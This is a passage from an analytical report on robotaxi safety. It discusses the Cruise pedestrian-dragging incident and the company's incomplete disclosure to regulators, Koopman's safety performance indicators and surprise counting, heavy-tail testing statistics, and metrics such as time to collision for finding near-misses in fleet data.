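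This warning was specific and serious, but it concerned a different mechanism from the one behind the October failure. The Cruise car dragged an adult, whom the software had correctly identified as a pedestrian for more than half a minute.

### The dragging and the missing twenty feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and its owner. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

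The Cruise car was travelling at about 18 mph. To miss the woman, it needed to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also noted that the software had checked whether the Nissan or the woman might cross the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other.

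The car stopped after hitting the woman, then moved again. Cruise explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor collision, so the car drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but it stopped when it detected interference with a wheel. She survived with serious injuries.

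A Cruise engineer discovered the dragging from the car's data and told colleagues in a 3:45 a.m. post. Senior leaders discussed it that morning, and more than 100 employees had received the information before the company began briefing officials. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

At the meeting with NHTSA, nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions, but the presenter's internet connection kept failing and the regulators may not have seen the end. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the company for the first collision. Cruise employees said that police, fire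 and transport officials in San Francisco got a full account that day.

A crash report that Cruise submitted also left out the dragging, although Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report Cruise filed with NHTSA after 30 days included it. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM, found no evidence that anyone had intended to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. It did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

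California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled its software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company laid off staff. GM later closed the robotaxi business.

Cruise could have restricted its own cars three weeks before the state did. On the afternoon after the accident, safety staff and engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

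Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. By the 3/N formula, five million miles without such an injury shows only that the rate is probably below 60 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for human drivers is 77 per 100 million miles for injuries of every kind, so Cruise's record on pedestrians was weak evidence of safety. That record also had little bearing on the decision, because any car with the same software might drive off again with a person underneath. Issues in Science and Technology reports that other companies' robotaxis have since kept moving after collisions too.

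### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been eroding rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets since 1981. The design allowed for no erosion, so the first case worried the engineers. They analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Later flights returned safely, which seemed to prove them right. When worse erosion appeared, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

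Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly risk lives. In her account, people see a departure from what they expected, find a reasonable case for tolerating it, and treat each harmless repetition as further support. They relax the standard a little each time without noticing how far it has shifted.

The response to Miller's near-crash report at Uber fits this account well, because a colleague said such incidents happened often, as if that made them less worrying. The phone violations fit only in part, because Uber punished the operators it caught. But it kept relying on one person to stay alert, and each uneventful trip made that arrangement look safer than it was.

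Other facts at Uber fit the comparison with NASA poorly. NASA's engineers studied the eroded seals and wrote down why they thought it was safe to fly. Uber, by Miller's account, left some incidents unexamined for days, which is closer to neglect. It had no formal safety plan, so it had few written standards to drift away from. It also chose to delay hard braking and switch off Volvo's system for technical reasons it could explain, not because it had gradually come to accept anomalies.

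The obstruction of emergency crews in San Francisco comes closest to Vaughan's pattern, because the cars kept running through dozens of incidents with no proven injury. Cruise's reported handling of the risk to children is a mixed case. The company treated the risk as a real danger when it cut daytime driving, but it also came to tolerate that risk by running the service without a full remedy.

The dragging itself does not fit the pattern of normalisation, in which a problem becomes so familiar that it no longer seems to matter. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Koopman and Widen describe earlier cases in which a Cruise car harmlessly moved off with someone underneath, so staff had no series of anomalies to get used to. The dragging was a surprise, and Vogt dismissed it as an "edge case", too rare to matter.

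### How many warnings came to nothing

Knowing about a crash makes the warnings before it look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the rest did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

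Reporters obtained Miller's email and Cruise's internal documents after the accidents had made both companies newsworthy. Similar emails at companies that had no serious accident mostly stay private, so nobody can count them.

A warning is informative only to the extent that it is more common before accidents than at other times. In symbols, if A is a serious accident and W a warning, then

odds of A given W = prior odds of A × P(W | A) / P(W | no A).

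If almost every test programme has a manager who complains about slow investigations, the last fraction is close to 1 and the complaint barely changes the odds. Uber and Cruise provide evidence only about the top of the fraction, because both had accidents.

The little evidence about minor events suggests that many of these warnings were weak. By Miller's figures, Uber's operators took control between 5,000 and 15,000 times for every object a car hit. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before anyone died on it. People familiar with Cruise's programme told The Information in 2018 that its cars often swerved and hesitated, five years before one dragged a pedestrian. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reported that officials in San Francisco criticised both companies. Waymo went on to have far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so predicting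 a disaster from those complaints alone would have been wrong in its case.

Warnings about a mechanism are more reliable because engineers can test them without waiting for an accident. Before March 2018, Uber could have simulated a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018, the simulated car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which system's commands took priority. It could have begun that work before the fatal crash too.

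Cruise had a harder task than Uber, because none of its known warnings involved a person trapped under a car. But Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, and its safety staff could have asked how a car would know that the way was clear. They could have asked this without predicting that a Nissan would throw someone into the car's path. Koopman and Widen likewise criticise moving a car before establishing where the person it has just hit is lying.

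## Koopman's proposal: count surprises and test the safety case against them

Employees at Uber and Cruise raised concerns, but nothing obliged anyone to act on them. Two years after the Tempe crash, Koopman and Michael Wagner, a colleague at the safety company Edge Case Research, proposed requiring operators to act on such concerns as a condition of putting driverless cars on the road.

### Deploying before anyone can be sure

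Carmakers traditionally assume that the first car they sell is safe enough and will need no changes apart from recalls. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that a developer of driverless cars can support that assumption. Only a large fleet on public roads can drive enough miles to show how safe it is, so the developer has to launch the fleet before it has the evidence to justify doing so.

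They illustrate the problem with an imaginary developer that tests its cars for 10 million miles, records 100 million miles of road data and uses the recordings to build 10 billion miles of simulation. Even if every test goes perfectly, an event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance (e^−1) of being absent from the recordings, and the simulations may then lack it too. If there are 100 such kinds of event, the recordings will miss about 37 of them, and the fleet will meet one of these about every 2.7 million miles.

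The developer can therefore expect its cars to be safe, but with a wide margin of error. Koopman and Wagner accept a launch in this position if the developer does four things:

- It tests, simulates and analyses the design as far as is practicable.
- It follows established engineering standards, even where methods for machine learning are still immature.
- It uses data from the cars in service to find problems, fix them and narrow the uncertainty.
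- It maintains a strong and open safety culture, so that commercial pressure does not wear down the first three.

They call the combination a positive trust balance. They adapted the name from "positive risk balance", the usual goal of causing less harm than human drivers do.

The third part requires a company that launches without knowing how safe its cars are to learn from near-misses. It must monitor the cars actively and respond to every incident, including those that hurt nobody. If near-misses are much more common than crashes and share their causes, the company can correct those causes before many people are hurt. That assumption needs its own evidence.

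A weakness of the proposal is that it lets a company launch based on a promise. Koopman and Wagner say a developer must not set a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. But they rely on safety culture to prevent this, which is little protection at a company like Uber. They also give no figure for how much uncertainty is too much.

Meanwhile, other road users carry the risk. A fleet twice as deadly per mile as human drivers would kill about five people a year if it drove 200 million miles annually, roughly Waymo's recent pace. A pilot fleet with the same death rate would probably kill nobody in two million miles. Koopman and Wagner allow for small pilots, and the smaller number of expected deaths is a good reason to insist on them.

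### A metric, a threshold and a claim

Koopman and Wagner use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect field data to the safety case. SPIs come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products published in 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation. Koopman was the standard's principal author.

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, hold that a measurement is an SPI only if it has both a threshold and a claim to test. For example, whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1% of pedestrians depends on what the car's other sensors catch and which claim relies on the camera. A measure of how smoothly the car corners may matter to passengers, but if no safety claim depends on it, it is only an ordinary business key performance indicator.

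When the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers call it an SPI violation and treat the claim as false. They had thought the claim always held, but the cars encountered a case where it didn't.

The car may not need to act at that moment, and some violations show up only in data from a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. Even if that claim is true, the chance of at least one incident in the first 50 million kilometres is 39%, so a single incident is weak evidence against it. The chance of three or more is 1.4%, so three would be hard to put down to luck.

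Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) gives examples of what to measure. Some concern the whole car, such as near-misses and traffic violations. Others concern the safety case's assumptions, such as how often one of three sensors disagrees with the other two, or how often a fallback system has to step in and whether it works. If the safety case assumes that a fallback works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, the fallback fails ten times as often as the developers thought.

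Another of Koopman's examples is an object whose classification keeps changing. Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian in Tempe, and counting such objects might have exposed the problem during earlier, harmless encounters with jaywalkers.

According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm that later occurred, and adjusting the indicators when the two disagree.

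### From a claim to a violation and back

One of Koopman's examples is a car with two computers, so that one can keep driving if the other fails. The designers assume each computer fails once a year, but on the road each fails every ten minutes. Koopman gives only those two rates, and the other details below are illustrative.

**Claim.** The safety case might claim that both computers are down together less than once in a billion hours of driving.

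If each computer fails λ times an hour, independently of the other, and takes r hours to restart, both will be down together about 2λ²r times an hour, because either computer can fail first and the other must then fail before the first is back. If a restart takes one second, r is 1/3,600, and the rate of joint failure reaches one per billion hours when λ is about 0.00134, or one failure per computer every 745 hours. The engineers make that the threshold, and the expected rate of one failure per computer a year is well within it.

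At six failures an hour, the computers violate the threshold on the first day. A passenger could ride all day without noticing, because the second computer keeps taking over. But by the same formula, both will fail together about once every 50 hours.

Engineers read the crash logs and trace the crashes to a new software release that gradually uses up the computer's memory, faster in busy traffic. Both computers run that release in the same traffic, so they tend to crash at about the same time. Even 50 hours was optimistic, because the formula is valid only if the computers fail independently.

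Repairing the memory fault brings the failure rate back down but leaves the mistaken assumption in the safety case. The engineers therefore replace the old claim with two new ones, each with its own SPI: that each computer fails less than once in 745 hours, and that the two do not fail close together more often than expected by chance.

Nobody was hurt in this story, but the violation mattered because the cars had been carrying people without the protection described in the safety case. If both computers failed on an empty road, only luck prevented harm, and a larger fleet would have more double failures and so more chances of a crash. At one double failure per 50 hours of driving, a thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would have 200 a day.

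An SPI that stays within its threshold is weaker evidence, because it can fail to detect violations of the claim it is meant to check, as the count of resolution advisories at Reagan National did not reveal the danger there. Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case is usually too large for engineers to attach an SPI to every claim.

### Counting surprises

SPIs test only the claims that somebody thought to include in the safety case. Koopman proposes counting surprises to estimate how much the safety case leaves out. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have long used the number of new bugs found each week to estimate how many remain.

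The operator first collects events that might be surprises, including near-misses, unexpected but harmless behaviour, and times when a test driver took over. Staff then examine each one. If the developers knew what the car should do but built it wrong, Koopman calls it a design defect and doesn't count it. If the situation was missing from the requirements or from the description of the ODD, it is a surprise. The number of surprises per hour or mile should fall as the system matures. A rise can mean that new software performs worse or that the roads have changed.

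This rate can help operators decide whether to launch. If testers meet a surprise every hour, passengers will too. If testers meet none in 100,000 hours, the 3/N formula gives an upper limit of about one surprise per 33,000 hours, as long as the software and driving conditions stay the same.

The count is also easy to get wrong. It falls when people stop looking, as the Army's empty file of near-misses near Reagan National shows, and it depends on how staff classify events. Waymo's developers knew that a car must wait for a school bus, so someone could file the 5 mph case as an ordinary defect, even though nobody had foreseen how the two pieces of software would interact. A company that wants a low surprise rate has an incentive to file such cases as defects. Publishing both counts would make that harder to hide.

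### The heavy tail

A company can know its surprise rate accurately and still not know how much it will gain by fixing what it finds. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) demonstrated this with two imaginary fleets. Each drives a billion test miles and meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, but the first faces 100 kinds of surprise and the second 100,000.

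Suppose there are n kinds of surprise, each occurring once every m miles on average. After N miles, the chance that a particular kind has not yet occurred is e^(−N/m). If engineers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, the remaining rate of surprises is (n/m) × e^(−N/m) per mile.

| After a billion miles of testing | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between events of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
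| Surprises met, if engineers fix nothing until the end | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average sightings of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen at least once | Over 99.99% | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

In the first fleet, engineers have almost certainly seen every kind of surprise. In the second, they investigate and fix about a thousand surprises, which increases the distance between surprises by 1%. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, because very rare events together make up a large share of the total.

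More driving would do little to lower the second fleet's surprise rate. Halving it would take about 69 billion miles, or nearly 350 years at the 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo has been driving. At that pace, the first fleet would halve its rate in about four months.

An operator can tell which of the two fleets its own resembles from how many of its surprises are repeats, but not from the surprise rate alone, which starts out the same for both. With 100 kinds of surprise, most of the thousand surprises would be repeats, while with 100,000 kinds only about five would be. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the share of observations belonging to kinds seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. An operator could apply this to its surprise log, though the estimate would depend on how finely it divides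 the kinds.

The two fleets are thought experiments, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of the slides. Real roads probably present a mixture of the two. Engineers would fix the common surprises quickly, and progress would then level off at what Koopman calls a ceiling.

There are plausibly many kinds of surprise, because driving situations are combinations of features, and just 20 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes this argument and adds that rare problems differ from one another, so fixing one leaves the rest. It also considers the objection that a tail must end somewhere, since an insurer's largest possible payout is finite. That objection is about the size of the worst loss, but Koopman's calculation depends on the number of different ways a loss can happen.

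If the second fleet is the realistic one, the feedback that Koopman and Wagner require will achieve little as long as it means patching one surprise at a time. A company that wants fewer surprises must make more general changes. Even without them, a fleet can be safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury record shows that a fleet can keep meeting new situations and still crash less than its human benchmark.

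### Ways around the tail

As a partial answer, Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends that engineers fix a class of causes instead of a single case. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise come from 100 underlying faults, each responsible for a thousand kinds. Each fault then causes a surprise once every 100 million miles. If engineers can find and repair a fault the first time any of its thousand kinds appears, the second fleet is in the same position as the first.

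Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers hadn't trained it on scenes with rain or roadworks. If they had added only a picture of a child in a yellow raincoat, the system might still have missed construction workers. Likewise, the useful lesson from the Tempe crash was that people cross outside crosswalks, whether or not they are pushing bicycles.

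This depends on the repair working. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* warns that retraining a system on a problem may not fix it, and cites Waymo's difficulties with school buses. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end machine learning, in which a trained network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages. Such a system may learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but engineers may struggle to work out which training data will remove a bad habit. Koopman acknowledges that this is speculation. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, which Koopman wrote in June 2026, raises the same explanation as a question.

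The car can also monitor for unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously. Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) propose monitors that would do this while the car is driving, since designers cannot list every hazard in advance. In Koopman's second fleet, a monitor that recognised 90% of surprises in time and brought the car to safety would increase the distance between unsafe surprises from one million miles to ten million. Nobody would need to have seen those kinds of surprise before. By comparison, the billion miles of patching gained only 1%.

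Ninety percent is optimistic, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about things they were not trained on. A network trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as one or the other, and may produce no sensible output for ice. A monitor that stops the car too readily also causes problems. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis got in firefighters' way.

Koopman describes current robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which people handle what the software can't. He argues that remote assistants are essential to safety, even though companies present their help as optional advice. For remote assistance to work, the car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, perhaps including what happened before the call, and have enough time and control to resolve the problem. Assistants will also make mistakes that the car can't catch.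 If an assistant wrongly says that a light isn't red, the car has no good way to find out before it enters the junction.

Remote help therefore does nothing about a surprise that the car fails to recognise. There may also be too few assistants when many cars need help at once, such as after a power cut. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, which is acceptable when the car is parked but too slow to stop it hitting someone moments later.

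An operator can also restrict the ODD. Ratiu and colleagues list responses to a violation that range from lowering the cars' speed to excluding an area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Excluding an area removes the surprises that happen there, including ones nobody has identified. Excluding a condition such as heavy snow is harder, because the car must recognise the snow.

Lower speed helps even with hazards that nobody has thought of. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 20 mph it has a quarter of the energy it has at 40 mph and needs much less room to stop. Koopman (2021) lists low speed as the main protection on early driverless shuttles in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*. However, driving slowly makes trips longer, and a slow car can be a hazard on a fast road.

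These measures don't depend on listing every surprise, so they suit a heavy tail better than patching does. They also fail in different ways. An operator that relies on remote help and run-time detection together has, in effect, only one safeguard against an unrecognised hazard. A speed limit still works when the software is wrong but reports high confidence.

### What Koopman thinks in 2026

Koopman concludes in the 2026 essay that operators will never catch all the edge cases, but need only catch enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Koopman writes that robotaxis are "not there yet" and that getting there could easily take a decade, if it is possible at all. Companies already conceded that training alone won't solve the problem when they turned to remote assistants.

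Koopman also objects to companies using the term "edge case" to play down an incident, as Cruise's chief executive reportedly did after the dragging. For Koopman, an edge case is anything that the training data represents poorly, however common it is on the street. Winter coats are an edge case for a car trained only in summer. Ordinary things can also combine into an edge case. For example, a car should respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign while waiting to cross than to a person directing traffic with a stop sign on a loose pole.

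Koopman goes further and counts every mistake by a driverless car as an edge case, unless equipment has failed. This seems too broad, because calling Waymo's 5 mph school-bus case a gap in the training data would point engineers towards collecting more pictures of buses, when they first needed to examine how two pieces of software interacted.

The warning about growth is more convincing. At one surprise per million miles, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would encounter one about every 17 days. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter with the same software would encounter one about every two days. Koopman suggests in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that expanding from the first hundred robotaxis to a national fleet takes about as much work as deploying the first hundred. Operators of a large fleet also find its faults sooner, but only if their investigators can keep up.

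### Updating the safety case

Many developers still write the safety case at the end of development, just to have it finished before launch. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want them to write it alongside the system and revise it while the vehicles are in service. Their example is an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow. The safety case claims that the truck correctly recognises snowfall, and an SPI tracks how often the truck fails to recognise it.

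When the truck misses snow too often, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the original threshold rested on a poor assumption and adjust the threshold. They may need better sensors or a narrower ODD, and then have to restructure the safety argument to match. If the safety case template lacked an important claim, they should correct the template for future vehicles too.

Adjusting the threshold is sometimes right, especially early on, when the first thresholds are partly guesses, but it is also the easiest and most dangerous option. A company that raises its threshold after every violation would be normalising deviance, much as NASA's engineers did. A sensible rule would require new evidence about the risk and approval from someone outside the product team before anyone loosens a threshold.

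*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate how far a violation should lower confidence in a claim. The researchers tested the method in a simulator, on software that detects traffic cones. In design tests the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of about 0.956 in the claim that it detects cones well enough. While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the software misses at least half of the nearby cones.

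Simply adding three bad frames out of ten to the test results would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves some of the belief directly into disbelief. In their simulations, confidence fell as soon as violations appeared and recovered slowly over the clean frames that followed.

The result is better read as an alarm than as a probability, because the penalty deliberately departs from standard statistics. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, though a cone hidden behind a truck may stay hidden for many frames. The simulator has a complete record of where the cones are, but an operator on a real road would have to infer missed cones from disagreements between sensors or from later review of the recordings.

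Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that test the monitoring process itself. One goes off when violations arrive faster than staff can analyse them, which calls for immediate precautions. Another goes off when people are harmed and none of the lower-level SPIs gave a warning. A third goes off when the same violation recurs after the company has responded to it. Waymo's cars would have set off the third when they kept passing stopped school buses after the software update. Such an indicator takes very little work to add once the original SPI exists, and it would stop a company from treating the release of a fix as proof that the fix worked.

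*The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri et al., 2025), a review of research on fast but safe development, finds that established car safety standards can make continuous updating difficult. One example is ISO 26262, which covers failures in vehicle electronics and software. Such standards are rigorous because a hurried update can introduce a new fault, as the release behind Waymo's 5 mph case did. But that rigour can also delay a repair while the cars keep driving.

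*Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* (Johansson and Koopman, 2022) proposes also using field data to revise the standards. Johansson and Koopman argue that nobody has shown clearly enough which of the required engineering practices make vehicles safer. They want developers to trace the connection from the safety case through each practice to what happens on the road, so that standards bodies can drop practices that don't help and add ones that do.

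This would be hard to do with one company's data. A company that follows every required practice cannot tell which of them prevented a crash, and serious crashes are too rare for it to compare one year's methods with the next. Standards bodies would need records of near-misses, SPI violations and engineering practices from many companies, collected in the same way and pooled as airlines pool their flight data.

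## BMW and Waymo: finding near-misses in fleet data

Companies have to find near-misses before standards bodies can pool them. Waymo's fleet has recently been driving about 50 million miles a quarter, which at an average of 25 mph is about 154,000 hours a week. Watching all the recordings would take nearly 4,000 people working full-time, so operators use software to pick out moments for people to review.

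### What sets off a review

Researchers have long searched recordings of human driving for near-misses. *The Alabama VIP older driver study rationale and design* describes a project that records older people's everyday driving. Analysts watch the video when sensors register a large change in the car's speed or position, when the driver presses a button to flag an incident, or when they notice something themselves. Robotaxi operators can use information from passengers, remote assistants and the software's records in place of a driver's button presses.

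| Trigger | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Late reactions to a hazard | Hazards the car never braked for |
| Evasive steering | Swerves around people or objects | Close calls in which only the other person swerved |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre (the system brings the car to a safe stop) | Failures the system recognises | Failures it does not recognise |
| Remote assistance request | Scenes the software cannot resolve | Scenes it misreads with confidence |
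| Traffic-rule check | Red lights run, stop signs ignored | Signs the software misread, and dangerous driving that is legal |
| Rider complaint | Frightening or odd behaviour | Trips without passengers, and anything riders don't notice |
| Complaint from the public, police or press | Trouble the car caused for people outside it | Events with no witness, or whose witness didn't know whom to tell |

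Hard braking and swerving are the easiest to detect, but someone has to set the threshold for "hard". The 100-Car study, which NHTSA published in 2006, used braking above 0.5 g or sideways acceleration above 0.4 g as a guide (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) reports that the study found roughly 30 times as many near-crashes as crashes. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) cites almost the same limits, 4.95 and 3.92 m/s². *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists a study that set them at only 1.5 and 1 m/s², and warns that such differences change the number of near-crashes found in the same recordings. Two companies' near-miss rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

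Antonsson works for Streetscope, a company that sells a rival measure, and rejects acceleration data altogether because an accelerometer can't detect other road users. A car can move smoothly into a crash, and a skilled driver brakes hard when a child runs into the road. In Tempe, Uber's software held back hard braking until it was too late, so a hard-braking trigger would have recorded nothing before the impact. But Antonsson goes too far in claiming that acceleration data has no correlation with risk. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) cites Bagdadi and Várhelyi's 2011 finding that jerky driving indicates a higher crash risk.

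Companies that test cars with a person at the wheel can also review each disengagement, when that person takes over or the system switches off. Antonsson considers the disengagement rate a poor measure of safety because it depends on the test driver's judgement, the route and company policy, and because some takeovers have nothing to do with the car's driving. These are good reasons not to rank companies by it, but they matter less to an engineer choosing which recordings to watch, since a takeover can mark a moment when a person in the car felt uneasy.

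### Measuring how close it was

General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts, as opposed to accidents, in 1968, as Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) recount in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. Researchers then looked for ways to express in numbers how close two road users had come to colliding. Three of their measures are still in common use:

- Time to collision (TTC), which Hayward defined in 1972, is the time until two vehicles collide if they keep their present speeds and paths. For a gap d and a closing speed v, TTC = d / v.
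- Required deceleration is the constant braking that a following vehicle needs in order to match the speed of the vehicle ahead before reaching it. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a = v² / 2d.
- Post-encroachment time (PET), usually credited to a 1978 paper by Allen, Shin and Cooper, applies where two paths cross. If the first road user leaves the crossing area at time t₁ and the second enters it at t₂, PET = t₂ − t₁.

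Suppose a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. The TTC is 20 / 10 = 2 seconds, and the required deceleration is 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the car brakes a second later, only 10 m remain and the required deceleration is 5 m/s², just over the 100-Car study's limit.

Combining the first two formulas gives a = v / (2 × TTC), so for a given TTC, the braking needed rises in proportion to the closing speed. With a TTC of 2 seconds, a car creeping towards a bumper at 1 m/s from 2 m away needs to brake at only 0.25 m/s², but a car closing at 30 m/s from 60 m away needs 7.5 m/s², close to the most that tyres can deliver. An alarm set at 2 seconds goes off for both. Antonsson cites the researcher van der Horst as saying that severe conflicts have a low TTC, but many conflicts with a low TTC are not severe.

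Planned maneuvers also cause false alarms. A driver who intends to overtake may approach the car ahead quickly, producing a low TTC and a high required deceleration before pulling out. A cyclist may deliberately pass just behind a moving car, which produces a PET of under a second but endangers no one.

The measures also miss real danger. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m apart, have a closing speed of zero, so their TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, but the second driver would have almost no time to react if the first braked. Engineers can detect tailgating with time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, which here is a third of a second. Plain TTC also assumes that speeds stay constant. If the leading car in the 20 m example is braking at 4 m/s², the collision is 1.5 seconds away instead of 2. A modified version of TTC instead assumes that both vehicles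 keep their present acceleration.

TTC often fails at junctions. Westhofen and colleagues explain that even when two predicted paths cross, the simplest model, which treats each vehicle as a moving point, almost never puts both at the same spot at the same instant, so TTC is usually infinite. PET works better at junctions, but it doesn't account for speed and exists only if both road users pass through the crossing area. A car that skids to a halt just short of a pedestrian, then waits for the person to cross, may have a long PET, which makes the encounter look safe.

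Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures. But more measures mean more thresholds, and *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) warns that in complicated traffic, fixed thresholds can understate the risk, or exaggerate it when the driver is in full control. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) proposes learning from data what is normal in each context and treating a conflict as an extreme case of ordinary interaction. For example, a two-metre gap that is normal in a queue would be alarming on a motorway. The method detects conflicts at least as well as a measure chosen in advance, but it does not calculate how uncertain its estimates are.

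None of these methods helps when a car drives without hesitation into a place where it should not be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that time-based measures treat only road users on a collision course as critical. When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and the road ahead is empty, its time to collision is infinite, and there is no second road user from which to calculate a post-encroachment time. The robotaxi also doesn't need to brake, and it doesn't swerve, stop or request help. A traffic-rule check will catch the error only if the software has read the bus's signals correctly.

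An operator can find such events only by checking the car's behaviour against information that the car's own software didn't produce at the time. This could be a complaint, a city's list of road closures, the tracks of other drivers who turned back, or the output of a slower, more powerful program that reprocesses the recording afterwards.

### Surprise as a number

Koopman's count of surprises depends on people judging what the developers failed to foresee. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo instead compute surprise as the gap between what a model predicted and what happened. They start from the observation that road users are often close together in everyday traffic, while conflicts are unplanned. The international definition of a near-crash likewise requires that at least one party did not plan the conflict.

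Their model, trained on recorded traffic, forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Each forecast is a probability distribution over several possible routes and positions. The researchers calculated surprise in four ways. In the formulas, P(x) is the probability of outcome x in the earlier forecast, and Q(x) is its probability in a newer forecast for the same moment.

- Surprisal is −ln P(x). It is high when the model considered the observed outcome unlikely.
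- Residual information is ln(P_max / P(x)), where P_max is the probability of the likeliest outcome. It is zero whenever the likeliest outcome occurs.
- Bayesian surprise is the sum of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x)) over all outcomes. It measures how far new evidence has shifted the forecast.
- Antithesis is the same sum, restricted to outcomes that the earlier forecast treated as unexpected and that have since become more likely.

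An invented example shows how they differ. A car can either stay in its lane or change lanes, and the newer forecast gives a 99% probability to whatever the car is doing now.

| Measure | Forecast 95% stay; car stays | Forecast 50% stay; car changes lanes | Forecast 95% stay; car changes lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Residual information | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.02 | 0.64 | 2.91 |
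| Antithesis | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |

The middle column could describe a car on a motorway with its indicator on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Neither outcome should surprise anyone, but surprisal and Bayesian surprise both register something, because the outcome resolves the model's uncertainty about which it was. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed residual information and antithesis to ignore cases like this.

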